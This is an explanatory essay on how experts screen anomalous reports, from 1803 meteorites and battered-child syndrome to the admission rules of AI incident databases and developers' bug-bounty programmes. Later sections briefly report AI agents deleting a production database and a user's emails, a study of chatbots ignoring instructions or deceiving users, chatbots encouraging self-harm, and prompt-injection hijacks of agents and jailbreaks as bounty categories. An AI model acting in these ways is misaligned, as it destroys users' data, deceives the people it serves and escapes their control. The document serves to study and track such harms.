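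On 26 April 1803, nearly 3,000 stones fell at L'Aigle in Normandy, about 70 miles from Paris. Dealers sold the stones in Paris, and people sang about them in the streets. The interior minister, Jean-Antoine Chaptal, asked for an investigation. Westrum suspects that he may only have wanted to end the clamour. The Institut de France, which had absorbed the old Academy, sent the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot.

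Biot set out on 26 June and questioned travellers about the stones on the way, according to Espace pour la vie (2023). At the scene he interviewed witnesses from many walks of life who had no reason to lie, and he drew the first map of where the stones from a fall had landed. The American Astronomical Society (2018) adds that he considered each witness's credibility and possible biases, and compared the fallen stones with the local rock. That comparison answers the objection from *La Décade*, because a stone that people had only noticed after a fireball would have matched the local rock. Biot presented his report on 18 July. He believed in meteorites before he went, but he recorded evidence that a doubter could check. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Didn’t Believe in Meteorites Until 1803* contrasts Biot with Chladni, who never visited a fall site or interviewed witnesses.

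Biot convinced nearly everyone that the stones fell, but scientists still disagreed about where they came from. Marvin shows that many went on believing that the stones formed in the atmosphere or came from lunar volcanoes, and that they dropped both ideas only after 1860. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* is therefore wrong to claim that almost everyone accepted an extraterrestrial origin after L'Aigle, unless "extraterrestrial" includes lunar volcanoes.

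### Westrum's three conditions

Westrum concludes that scientists accepted meteorites only once they had a way to evaluate the reports, a theory to explain them, and eyewitness testimony that nobody could discredit.

Chemical analysis gave scientists a way to evaluate the reports. Westrum argues that before it, accepting a fall meant taking the word of peasants, clergy and lawyers for something no savant had confirmed, which would have given people outside science some control over what counted as science. Once chemists could tell a meteorite from an ordinary rock, they no longer depended entirely on the witnesses. Westrum adds that the evidence in 1801 differed from the evidence in 1772 only in quantity. That seems too harsh on Lavoisier and his colleagues, since Marvin notes that the quantitative test for nickel that a chemist used on the Argentine iron in 1799 dated only from 1797.

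Most savants accepted the theory, put forward by Biot and the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, that the stones came from volcanoes on the moon. It was false, and Chladni had already published a better one. Evidently, even an incorrect explanation could make a report more credible if it showed that the event broke no law of nature. Westrum quotes a contemporary, LaCroix, who reasoned that if no physical agent could produce an event, the report of it must be false. If some agent could, one should replace denial with doubt and look for confirmation. This rule is weak because it requires a complete list of physical agents, and the savants' list did not include small bodies in space.

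The condition about testimony depended less on the number of witnesses than it seems. Barbotan had 300 witnesses and a signed legal document, but L'Aigle also had a member of the scientific community who went there, chose whom to question and judged the answers himself.

These conditions describe the French savants better than they describe others. The Italians accepted the Siena stones without Howard's chemistry or an agreed theory. Howard persuaded some chemists a year before L'Aigle. Guillaume-Antoine DeLuc, a Genevan who knew the reports well, believed none of them until L'Aigle and accepted even that one reluctantly. Because the chemistry, the lunar theory and the L'Aigle testimony all arrived within a few years, we cannot tell from this one case whether scientists needed all three.

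### Why silence proved so little

In 1759 John Pringle, a future president of the Royal Society, reviewed the accounts of fireballs he could find and concluded that none had ever reached the ground. If they had, he wrote, "there must have been long ago so strong evidence of the fact" as to remove all doubt. He assumed that people who saw a fall would report it and that the report would survive, which Westrum calls the fallacy of complete reporting. Yet the Royal Society's own journal had published an account in 1718 of a fireball striking the earth in Jamaica.

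Reporting was still incomplete in the twentieth century, when nobody doubted that meteorites existed. Harvey Nininger, who spent most of his life searching for them, found that people often underestimated the number of falls in an area, the material in each fall and the total reaching the Earth. At one site in Texas, the known weight rose from 68.2 pounds to 1,500. This increase measures uncollected stones, not unreported falls, but it shows how incomplete a record can be even when experts want reports. Nininger also met people who had kept quiet about a find to avoid embarrassment.

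Westrum separates this from a second mistake, the fallacy of centrality, which is to assume that if reports existed, one would know of them. Guillaume-Antoine DeLuc and his brother Jean-André made similar cases against meteorites, and Westrum quotes a "DeLuc" who thought that alleged falls were optical illusions involving stones already on the ground. This DeLuc cited the Amazon region, which has few stones and, he believed, no reports of falls. He did not know that someone had found an enormous mass of iron in Brazil in 1784, because nobody published the discovery until 1816.

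Pringle's presumption was reasonable for ordinary events, as Westrum concedes. If something less strange had been falling on Europe, the Royal Society would probably have heard about it. The inference failed for meteorites because disbelief discouraged people from reporting them. Tata stayed silent for nearly forty years. William Bingley had two pieces of a stone that fell in Ireland in 1779 and was ridiculed whenever he showed them. He wrote to a magazine only in 1796, after King's book had made the subject respectable.

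### Hidden events and the battered child

In 1982 Westrum extended this argument to what he called hidden events, which seem so implausible that witnesses hesitate to report them. One of his examples was battered child syndrome, where, unlike in the meteorite case, the witnesses who failed to recognise or report what they saw were trained experts.

Doctors had long seen the injuries. The French pathologist Ambroise Tardieu published 32 cases of cruelty to children in 1860 and complained in 1879 that the study had attracted no attention. Crane (2015), in *The bones tell a story the child is too young*, traces the modern history to the radiologist John Caffey, who described six infants in New York in 1946. All had bleeding under the skull, and X-rays showed several broken bones in their arms and legs. None had a bone disease, and no parent reported an accident. Caffey wrote that the fractures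 appeared to come from injury, but did not say who had caused it. Frederic Silverman described three more infants in 1953 and suggested that parents might be unaware of an injury, forget it, or inflict it and deny it.

Most doctors gave other diagnoses, such as rare brittle-bone diseases, bleeding disorders, spontaneous bleeding under the skull, or just "failure to thrive". *From Pachymeningitis Hemorrhagica to Abusive Head Trauma* describes how earlier physicians had recorded the bleeding carefully but interpreted its different forms as separate conditions. Like the Academy's lightning explanation, each diagnosis could explain a case without anything unthinkable having happened.

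Crane gives several reasons why doctors did not suspect the parents. Medical training taught them to believe what parents said. The idea that a mother or father had done this was, as the *British Medical Journal* put it in 1969, "so repugnant to natural feeling" that it did not readily come to mind. Families were private, and the children were often too young or too frightened to talk. A doctor who became suspicious would have to accuse someone on the basis of an X-ray, which shows that a bone broke but not whether it was an accident.

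In 1955 Paul Woolley and William Evans tested the rival explanation, that some infants had unusually fragile bones, using records from a children's hospital in Michigan for 1946 to 1954. They found no consistent evidence for it. Children who left their homes for periods from a week to several months developed no new injuries, whereas a bone disease would have continued to cause them. Like Chladni, Woolley and Evans learned this by putting together cases that different people had seen one at a time, but even they did not state outright that the parents were violent.

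In 1962, the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and four colleagues, including Silverman, published *The Battered-Child Syndrome*. Kempe had spent the previous decade talking about non-accidental injury, but few people had listened. The article gave the condition a provocative name and listed signs that should make doctors consider it, including a fracture of any bone, bleeding under the skull, bruising, sudden death, and injuries that did not fit the parents' story. Because of this last sign, doctors were now supposed to treat a parent's poor explanation as evidence of abuse rather than as the end of the inquiry.

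The name spread beyond medicine to newspapers, and in Britain the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children set up a Battered Child Research Unit in 1967. By then every American state had passed a law on reporting suspected abuse, so there was a formal channel for cases that doctors used to explain away. Crane finds that the term faded after 1970, as social workers became involved and people came to prefer "non-accidental injury" and "child abuse". The same article presented the name, the X-rays and the diagnostic signs, and its authors were eminent, so it is hard to separate the effect of the name from that of the other factors.

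Doctors kept making errors after the condition was named. In *Curiosity and critical thinking*, Deye reviewed 18 cases in which doctors had missed abuse at an earlier visit. The review found that they had accepted inadequate explanations for injuries and had not questioned children old enough to talk. Doctors also sometimes diagnose abuse that did not happen, and *When the misdiagnosis is child abuse* (Clifford, 2020) describes the damage this does to families. A fracture of any bone is a good reason to consider abuse, but it is far too little evidence to conclude that a parent is guilty.

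### Two rejections that were right

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new form of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. To detect it, he watched a small spark or a faintly glowing screen in a dark room and judged by eye that it grew brighter when the rays reached it. Other French researchers soon reported N-rays from tempered steel and human nerves, but several prominent physicists in Britain and Germany tried the experiments and saw no effect.

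The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904 and described his tests there in a letter to *Nature*. In one demonstration, a hand placed in the path of the rays was supposed to dim the screen. Wood saw no change, so he asked the observers to say when his own hand was in the way. Their answers bore no relation to its position. In another, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, whose bright points Blondlot's group located to within fractions of a millimetre. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and they went on finding the bright points in the same places. He also replaced a steel file, supposedly a source of rays, with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the observer still reported the effect.

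Failed replications elsewhere had been inconclusive, because supporters could say that the foreign observers' eyes were not sensitive enough. Wood avoided this defence by testing the people who claimed to see the effect, using their own apparatus, without letting them know whether the supposed cause was present. A French journal later proposed a similar test with sealed boxes, but Blondlot declined, saying the phenomena were too delicate.

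In the other case, Louis XVI appointed commissioners in 1784 to investigate animal magnetism, an invisible fluid with which the physician Franz Anton Mesmer claimed to cure disease. The commissioners included Lavoisier, Benjamin Franklin and Le Roy, who had investigated the fireball of 1771. Patients under treatment coughed, convulsed and fainted, and many said they felt better. Mesmer would not take part, but his follower Charles Deslon agreed to demonstrate the method.

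Deslon magnetised an apricot tree in Franklin's garden and supplied a 12-year-old boy he considered sensitive to the fluid. The commissioners blindfolded the boy and led him to four other, untreated trees. He sweated and coughed at the first, felt worse at the next two, and fainted at the fourth, which was supposedly too far from the apricot tree for the fluid to affect him. Deslon replied that all trees are naturally magnetic. The commissioners answered that nobody sensitive to magnetism could then safely walk in a garden. In another test, a woman had a crisis after drinking ordinary water that she thought was magnetised, then calmly drank a cup of water that had been magnetised.

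The commissioners concluded that the fluid did not exist and that imagination produced most of the effects, but they did not deny that the boy had fainted. Wood's dismissal went further, because he showed that there was nothing to see. A screener who had rejected the patients' reports outright would have been right about magnetism but wrong about what happened in Deslon's treatment room.

Lavoisier's investigations of 1768 and 1784 differed in whether the claim could be tested repeatedly. In 1784 the commissioners could ask Deslon to magnetise another tree, but in 1768 nobody could make another stone fall at Lucé. As far as these cases show, Lavoisier was no more credulous or dogmatic in one year than in the other. Westrum makes a related point about ball lightning. He thought scientists would go on doubting it because they had so little control over the data. Failing a repeatable test is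 strong evidence against a claim, but a lack of repeatable results is much weaker evidence when no such test is possible.

There is also a case for dismissing some reports without testing them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Westrum cites, argued that strange experimental results often come from errors that are very hard to trace, and that scientists may do better to ignore such results than to spend years refuting them. His argument is more persuasive when refutation would take years than when it takes a single visit, as it did for Wood.

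### What such cases can show

People retell the story of the peasants who reported meteorites because the peasants were right, but they rarely retell cases where scientists correctly rejected a report, such as a claim that a fossil had fallen with the lightning. Suppose scientists reject 1,000 reports, of which 10 are true, and later writers retell 8 of the true ones and only 2 of the 990 false ones. A reader who knows only the retold stories would think that 80% of rejections are mistaken, when the real figure is 1%.

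The true figure for any period is unknown, and any estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because a true report that nobody ever vindicated still looks like a correct dismissal. Meteorites left solid objects that chemists could analyse thirty years later, but most strange events leave nothing to analyse.

Occasionally someone who handled many reports described the ones that were later forgotten. James Ritchie, a keeper at the Royal Scottish Museum, wrote to an author on sea serpents that people sent the museum the supposed remains of monstrous land animals, which turned out to be "very ordinary things after all". He said that anyone who had seen these specimens would put very little faith in the casual observations of sailors and others, even those backed by affidavits. The letter, which Westrum mentions in a note, gives no numbers, but it suggests that a museum's daily experience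 supported scepticism much more than one would expect from the history of meteorites.

Successful cases also become tidier as people retell them. Domenico Troili described a stone that fell in Italy in 1766, and Marvin complains that later writers credited him with realising that it came from space. Troili had argued repeatedly that a volcano had ejected it. Such retellings exaggerate how much the people who were right got right and how foolish their critics were.

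Lists of vindicated anomalies can lend credibility to unconfirmed claims. According to a summary in Science Frontiers, a 1985 article by Westrum described meteorites, battered children and the coelacanth, a fish that scientists had thought extinct, and then discussed ball lightning and spontaneous human combustion. The first three cases show that experts can be wrong to dismiss a report, but they don't make spontaneous human combustion any more likely. That depends on the evidence from the fires.

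Westrum was careful about this in 1978, when people most wanted to compare meteorites with UFOs. He had already studied reports of both UFOs and sea serpents, and he called the parallels with meteorites "suggestive, although far from exact". Believers in UFOs cited the meteorites as proof that scientists resist new ideas, while critics cited them to show how much better the evidence for meteorites had been. Westrum thought both sides often relied on inaccurate histories. He wrote that it was an open question how far the case generalises, and that his conclusions could only be tentative until someone had studied more cases.

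Westrum thought that ridicule could be suppressing UFO reports, as it had suppressed reports of falling stones, and that studying many reports might prove useful again. But a chemist could analyse a meteorite without trusting the person who brought it in. Westrum noted that the photographs and supposed landing traces of UFOs were only as reliable as the witnesses who vouched for them.

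## What the incident databases require before they admit a report

An editor at the AI Incident Database usually can't examine the AI system herself and works from a document that describes what it did. Atherton and McGregor wrote the second version of their editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026, for people in this position. It contains five questions to ask about each case. The first four concern whether the event is of the right kind, and only the last concerns the quality of the evidence.

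### Five questions

The editors keep sources and events separate. They call each source a "report", whether it is a court filing or a social-media post, and attach it to an incident record that summarises the event in their own words. Ten articles about one crash make one incident with ten reports. If no record of the event exists yet, the editor asks:

1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that someone could trace? A trend or a general criticism is not enough.
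2. Can she identify an AI system? The model's name may be unknown, but the source must establish that some AI capability played a part.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Did someone or something suffer harm, or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts, and can she describe what is uncertain without speculating?

For the third question, Atherton and McGregor suggest a but-for test, which means asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If so, the event is not an AI incident. In one of their examples, a company's AI programme exposed employees' data because of ordinary faults in its access controls. No AI component caused the exposure, so the case is outside the database's scope. The system doesn't have to malfunction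 or be the only or main cause of the harm. Fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool passes the test even if the tool worked perfectly.

The test is harder to apply when a person could have done the same thing without AI. A fraudster who has a chatbot write his emails could have written them himself, perhaps more slowly and to fewer victims. The answer then depends on how much difference "substantially the same" allows, and two careful editors might disagree.

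The threshold for harm is fairly low, but Atherton and McGregor want a consequence "that matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction". A court filing that someone had to correct, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to a reputation may qualify, but a user's annoyance or a product's failure to answer does not.

The same behaviour can therefore be an incident in one case and not in another. A legal citation invented by a chatbot is an incident if a lawyer files it with a court, but normally a product error or an issue if the lawyer notices it in a private draft. The rule makes sense for a collection of harms, but a researcher who wants to know how often chatbots invent citations will find only the cases that nobody caught in time.

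### Exclusions, issues and variants

Atherton and McGregor list seven kinds of material that editors should presume are not incidents:

- forecasts, thought experiments and speculative scenarios
- general criticism of a product or technology
- benchmark failures and errors that stay inside testing or private drafting
- demonstrations of an attack that nobody has used to cause harm
- routine downtime, degraded performance and ordinary inconvenience
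- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the destination for some data
- aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events

An editor can override any of these presumptions if the source also documents a concrete event that passes the tests for cause and harm. For example, an outage would count if it interrupted emergency care.

Some of the excluded material is recorded as an issue, and the rest is left out. The guide's examples suggest that a source qualifies as an issue if it points to a harm that could still happen. A paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack is an issue. A chatbot outage that merely inconvenienced thousands of people is outside the scope, because it was over once the service came back.

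A repeat of a known failure may count as a "variant", a distinct event that should normally involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the two events, Atherton and McGregor prefer to link them as "related incidents", because calling them variants would imply a shared mechanism that nobody has established. Editors can also give a repeat its own incident record when merging the two would hide differences in place, people or official response.

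### Where a social-media post ranks

The fifth question requires at least one good source. Atherton and McGregor rank the candidates for the "baseline" source, which an editor uses to establish that the event happened.

| Rank | Prefer | Avoid where possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A primary public document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's disclosure | A primary document that is inaccessible or that ordinary readers can't interpret |
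| 2 | An independent report with clear sourcing and a stable address | A paywalled article, if an equally good free one exists |
| 3 | A specialised or local source with facts found nowhere else | A rewrite that adds no reporting |
| 4 | A firsthand social-media post, if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it | Screenshots or reposts whose origin nobody can recover |

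Taken literally, the "or" in the fourth row lets an editor base an incident record on a single uncorroborated post, provided that she can save a copy and nothing more direct exists. She would still need to be able to answer the other four questions from the post. An anonymous screenshot that has passed through several accounts is much weaker evidence, because nobody can go back to the person who took it.

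A post often enters a database through a journalist's article. The baseline source for the incident with Summer Yue's inbox was a Business Insider article, which would rank second, while her own post would rank fourth. The article may have added some checking, but its account of what the agent did still came from her. The same account can therefore move up the ranking without any new evidence about the failure. Atherton and McGregor partly guard against this by telling editors to consider how close a source is to the event and how independent it is. They also warn that a company may protect itself from blame in its own disclosure, even though such disclosures rank first.

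### Recording an allegation

The editors of the AI Incident Database record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, and they word each record to show how strong the evidence is. They use "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title when the facts come from an accuser or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits the event, they state it directly but stay cautious about any wider wrongdoing. They can report a court's finding as a finding, but they still call misconduct "alleged" after a settlement without an admission.

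This policy lets editors accept weaker evidence than they could if they were vouching for each event. An attributed allegation does less harm than a stated fact if it turns out to be false, so editors can justify publishing it at a lower probability of being true. It can still harm the company, because the company's name is on the record and anyone who counts incidents by company will probably drop the word "reportedly". Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to read the attached sources and not to treat an incident's title as a finding of liability or technical cause.

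Editors can also correct a record later. If new reporting undermines a central fact, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, they should pause or revise the record. If they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved, they may have to reclassify or remove the record.

### From open submissions to written presumptions

The AI Incident Database started with fewer rules. Its *Defining an “AI Incident”* explained that computer scientists and philosophers had never agreed on what artificial intelligence is, so the editors would accept or reject reports under "adaptive criteria," a set of rules that would grow over time. The database's *About* page said, "When in doubt of whether an event qualifies as an incident, please submit it!" and added that the project would reach shared criteria by working through the submissions.

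Version 2 came largely from that process. Its rules for outages, deepfakes, legal filings and influence campaigns seem to have been written in response to cases that editors had argued about. The invitation advises submitters and Version 2 advises editors, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. A person in doubt can still report a chatbot that went offline, but the editor now has a written presumption against admitting the report. An earlier editor might have used it to work out what the rule should be.

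The early collection was also selective. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, began with links that others had gathered, ran Google searches based on them, and read the relevant results from the first three pages. He left out hypothetical and academic cases and those that had caused no real harm. The page calls the result a collection of "public incidents", meaning ones notorious enough to have been covered by the popular or research press. A chatbot failure that only the user saw would have had little chance of being included.

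Most new incidents don't seem to come from members of the public who are unsure about their reports, either. The *About* page's leaderboard credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with submitting 902 new incidents. Anonymous submitters come second with 156. So in many cases the person who found the source also works under the rules for admitting it, and he first screens reports when he decides what to search for and read.

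### What the editors cannot find out

Editors cannot settle some questions even when they apply the rules carefully. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems that arose in a collection of more than 750 incidents. It distinguishes facts that are unavailable to the editor from facts that nobody can obtain.

Technical details are often unavailable. A developer may know which version of a model was running and how it was configured, but the news article doesn't include this. In other cases the developer doesn't know either. Customers may have altered the system or connected it to other software. The logs may be incomplete, or someone may have destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a law requiring companies to report incidents would leave some of these gaps.

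The extent of harm can be just as uncertain. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. Because many children went into foster care, it is also unclear when the harm ended. An editor could record one long incident or one for each family, and the choice would change any count based on the database. With intangible harms, an annotator often cannot tell whether the harm occurred or only could have occurred.

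Uncertainty about cause is the most fundamental, because the but-for test depends on what would have happened without the AI system, and nobody can rerun the event to find out. Paeth and colleagues think this should not stop people from keeping records, since similar doubts have not stopped aviation or cybersecurity. But they acknowledge that the database's core editing method did not explicitly deal with uncertainty and left that to the taxonomies that others apply afterwards. Version 2 adds guidance on cautious wording and a template for noting who says that AI was involved, but no scale for recording how confident an editor is.

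The editors seem to have become stricter about harms to society. Paeth and colleagues discuss Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. They could not say whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the editors had chosen to index such cases anyway. Under Version 2, a source that offers only an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity is classed as an issue until someone identifies the underlying events, so Incident 348 might well start as an issue today.

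Older entries are therefore an unreliable guide to what editors will now admit. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues used a language model to search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six were about individual people, three reported safety tests that had elicited such replies, and three were composite accounts, including a warning from the American Psychological Association. Version 2 presumes against admitting aggregate claims or failures that occur inside testing. It applies to new work by default, and Atherton and McGregor want any broad clean-up of old records to be a planned project.

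### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) began in June 2019 as a private project on the risks that AI poses to reputations, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It is now an independent public resource. People select its entries by hand, as they do at the AI Incident Database, but AIAAIC also covers algorithms and automation that may not count as AI, and it accepts "controversies" as well as incidents. A public dispute over a system could therefore belong in AIAAIC before anyone had identified a harmed person.

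The OECD's monitor works automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that has run since November 2024:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
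3. The same two models classify the individual articles, using their full text. The most common label among the articles overrides the label from the summary. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an "incident" becomes a "hazard".
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and details of harm from three articles. It also compares the new event with similar existing ones and decides whether to merge them.

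About 1,000 AI-related events go through this process daily. The OECD says in one place that around 10 a day are admitted and in another that 30 are, so the admission rate is between 1% and 3%. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be entered as a separate event, so one failure can become two entries. Under the published method, an informal report has to become news before it can be admitted, though the OECD is developing a process for open submissions. Entries from 2026 mention a category called "complementary information", which the methodology does not list, so the sorting has probably changed since the OECD described it.

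Classifying an entry by the label most of its articles receive is a weak check on a single bad label when all the articles repeat the same source. The OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) lists 15 articles about one study, which collected nearly 700 cases of chatbots and agents ignoring instructions or deceiving users. The monitor labelled 14 articles as describing an incident and the other as describing a hazard, on the grounds that it reported no direct harm. Two of the 14 have the same headline. The majority label reflects how most outlets wrote up the study and adds almost no evidence about whether the harms occurred.

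The AI Incident Database would handle this study differently. Its editors would file it as an issue if it reported only a pattern. If it identified particular cases, they could test each one separately, and perhaps admit some of those involving deleted emails but leave out those in which a chatbot only disobeyed instructions.

The OECD's hazard category also includes events that don't involve a malfunction. In June 2026 the monitor labelled US export controls on an Anthropic model as a hazard, because losing access could plausibly harm South Korea's cyber defences. *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (OECD, 2026) states that nobody had yet reported any actual harm. This event would probably fail the question about cause in Atherton and McGregor's rules, because the feared harm comes from a government's decision to withhold an AI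 system, not from anything the system did.

Researchers who use the OECD's monitor sometimes screen its entries again. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the monitor with the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and checked each of the monitor's records for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed to it. After removing duplicates, they had 2,872 incidents from the two hand-curated databases together and another 6,129 from the monitor. Automatic collection evidently finds many cases that the hand-curated databases lack, even after hazards are removed. The monitor's details may be less dependable. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing the severity of AI harms, uses AIAAIC's data because the monitor's automated labels often record the affected people inconsistently.

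The OECD uses language models to determine which reports it admits. The AI Incident Database has also used one, but to classify incidents already in its collection, with a tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). Allmendinger and colleagues did most of their own screening with a language model, which agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

### Three reports under the rules

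The published rules give fairly clear results for three hypothetical reports. The right-hand column assumes that the press has covered the story, since otherwise the OECD's monitor would never detect it.

| Report | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deleted a company's production database, and an engineer has posted the logs | Incident | Probably an incident, as harm to property |
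| A screenshot shows a chatbot threatening a user, and nobody acted on it | Issue, unless the reply itself hurt someone | Incident, hazard or unrelated, depending on how the articles describe it |
| Many users complain that a model has become worse | Outside scope | Probably unrelated |

A production database is the live one that a company's service depends on, so losing it is a specific event with an obvious victim. The cause is clear from the logs, which show that the agent issued the command, not a colleague or a scheduled script. It doesn't matter for admission whether the engineer carelessly gave the agent too much access, because the but-for test covers delegated authority. Other users asked Yue whether she had made a beginner's mistake, but a yes would not keep the case out. The logs' rank as a source depends on who publishes them. They would rank first in a company's official post-mortem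 and fourth on the engineer's personal account.

The case is less clear if the company restored everything from a backup. A near harm requires that something independent of the AI system prevented the loss, but Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include databases and an organisation's workflows. Editors could therefore disagree about whether the backup was an outside rescue or a built-in safeguard that worked. They wouldn't have to settle this if customers had lost money while the service was down, since that would itself be harm. If the agent had deleted only a test database, the exclusion for failures inside testing would apply, and the report would probably be classed as an issue. If the same agent later did the same thing to another company, that would be a variant.

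The threatening reply easily passes the first three questions if the screenshot is genuine, but it may fail the fourth. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to count a harmful reply as an incident only if there is something beyond falsehood or offensiveness, such as reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury or a credible chain of events leading to harm. If the user laughed and closed the window, the report is at most an issue, on the grounds that the chatbot might say the same thing to someone more vulnerable.

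But a threat can hurt someone even if nobody acts on it. Allmendinger and colleagues count Google's Gemini telling a student to die in November 2024 as an incident, with the student as the person harmed. Identical replies can therefore be classified differently depending on how the recipient took them and whether he said so in public. The screenshot also has to satisfy the fifth question. An editor could work from the user's original post if she could preserve it, but with a cropped image from an unknown account, she has no one to ask whether the reply was real, what the user had typed before it, or how he felt afterwards.

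The complaints about a worse model fail for a different reason. They describe degraded performance, which is on the list of exclusions, and they may not identify any particular event. Having many complaints doesn't make them admissible. Writing about outages, Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to "use scale as a substitute for harm". A thousand complaints may be good evidence that something changed, at least if the users didn't all get the idea from one another. But an editor could accept that the model had become worse and still leave the complaints out, because admission depends on what happened to somebody as a result.

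One of those users might be a small firm that relied on the model to prepare its invoices and, after the change, billed hundreds of customers the wrong amount. An editor could admit that report without deciding whether the model had really declined, because it describes a specific event with a financial loss. But she would first have to notice it among the complaints about duller prose and slower replies.

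## How AI developers have handled reports from users and outsiders

A database editor can leave out a complaint that a model has become worse, because it describes no victim or event. The developer has more reason to investigate, since it keeps the logs, can change the system, and will lose customers if the complaint is true. But the developer of a popular product receives a great many complaints, and how far each one gets depends a good deal on which channel the user happened to choose.

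### Where a report can go

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a "thumbs down" button in its apps and a feedback command in Claude Code, its programming agent. It also lists four ways for outsiders to report problems: a form for security vulnerabilities, bug bounties (programmes that pay people for reporting flaws), an email address for safety problems, and informal contact with researchers. The bounties have the most detailed rules, which exclude most of what an ordinary user would complain about.

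Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical faults in the company's websites and apps, such as a hole that lets an attacker run commands on a database. It excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses". Anthropic's public bounty on the platform HackerOne also excludes harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). People can email reports of these problems to the company if they include enough detail for staff to replicate them. Anthropic promises in the policy to acknowledge a security report within three business days, but the policy sets no deadline for answering the emails.

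Anthropic uses its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* to find one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, which works for any harmful request. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. OpenAI has a similar private programme and has doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for dangerous problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack an agent, if the hijack works at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by an agent if they indicate "plausible and material harm". Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only make a model swear or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine.

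Google's AI bug bounty programme, launched in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* notes that the programme excludes jailbreaks and "alignment issues". Google wants people to report these inside the product, with details of the model and the context, because it considers a reward programme the wrong way to handle content problems.

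There are reasons not to pay for such reports. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something false within minutes, so a company that paid for each example would soon be paying for thousands, and for even more once people used machines to write the reports. Content faults may also have no single fix. But if Summer Yue's email agent had come from OpenAI, the company's bounty might have covered her report, provided that hundreds of deleted emails count as material harm. Google's bounty would not have covered it, because nobody had attacked her. At Anthropic, she would have had the email address or the feedback command.

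OpenAI's 50% rule is easier to defend as a way of saving staff time than as a measure of danger. Five tries will almost always reveal a hijack that works half the time but will usually miss one that works once in a hundred. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that staff who cannot reproduce a fault don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or they need to keep trying. A hijack with a 1% success rate would still take over about 100 agents if an attacker planted its text on a web page that 10,000 of them read.

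### Flaws that fall outside the bounties

Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that arrangements like these keep companies from hearing about many flaws. Their article summarises *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors. Bounties that cover AI often accept only security flaws, and at many companies the only other channel is an email address. Independent researchers may not know what to report, when, or to whom. Some also have reason to fear legal action, because a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. Many researchers therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that several companies' systems share.

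Longpre told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that people either quietly email the developer about a flaw and never hear of it again, or shame the company on social media (*A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, 2025). Neither approach ensures that anyone fixes the flaw.

The paper makes three proposals. Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's output, they would also report how often the bad output appears. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and would extend their bounties to safety and trustworthiness flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every company affected and decide how long to wait before telling the public.

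A figure for how often a failure occurs would help Google's staff decide whether to try reproducing it five times or five hundred. Researchers are better placed to provide this than ordinary users, who seldom have the patience to run a prompt a hundred times. Almost any user could supply the time and the product version. The centre would need its own screeners, who would face the same questions about which reports to believe.

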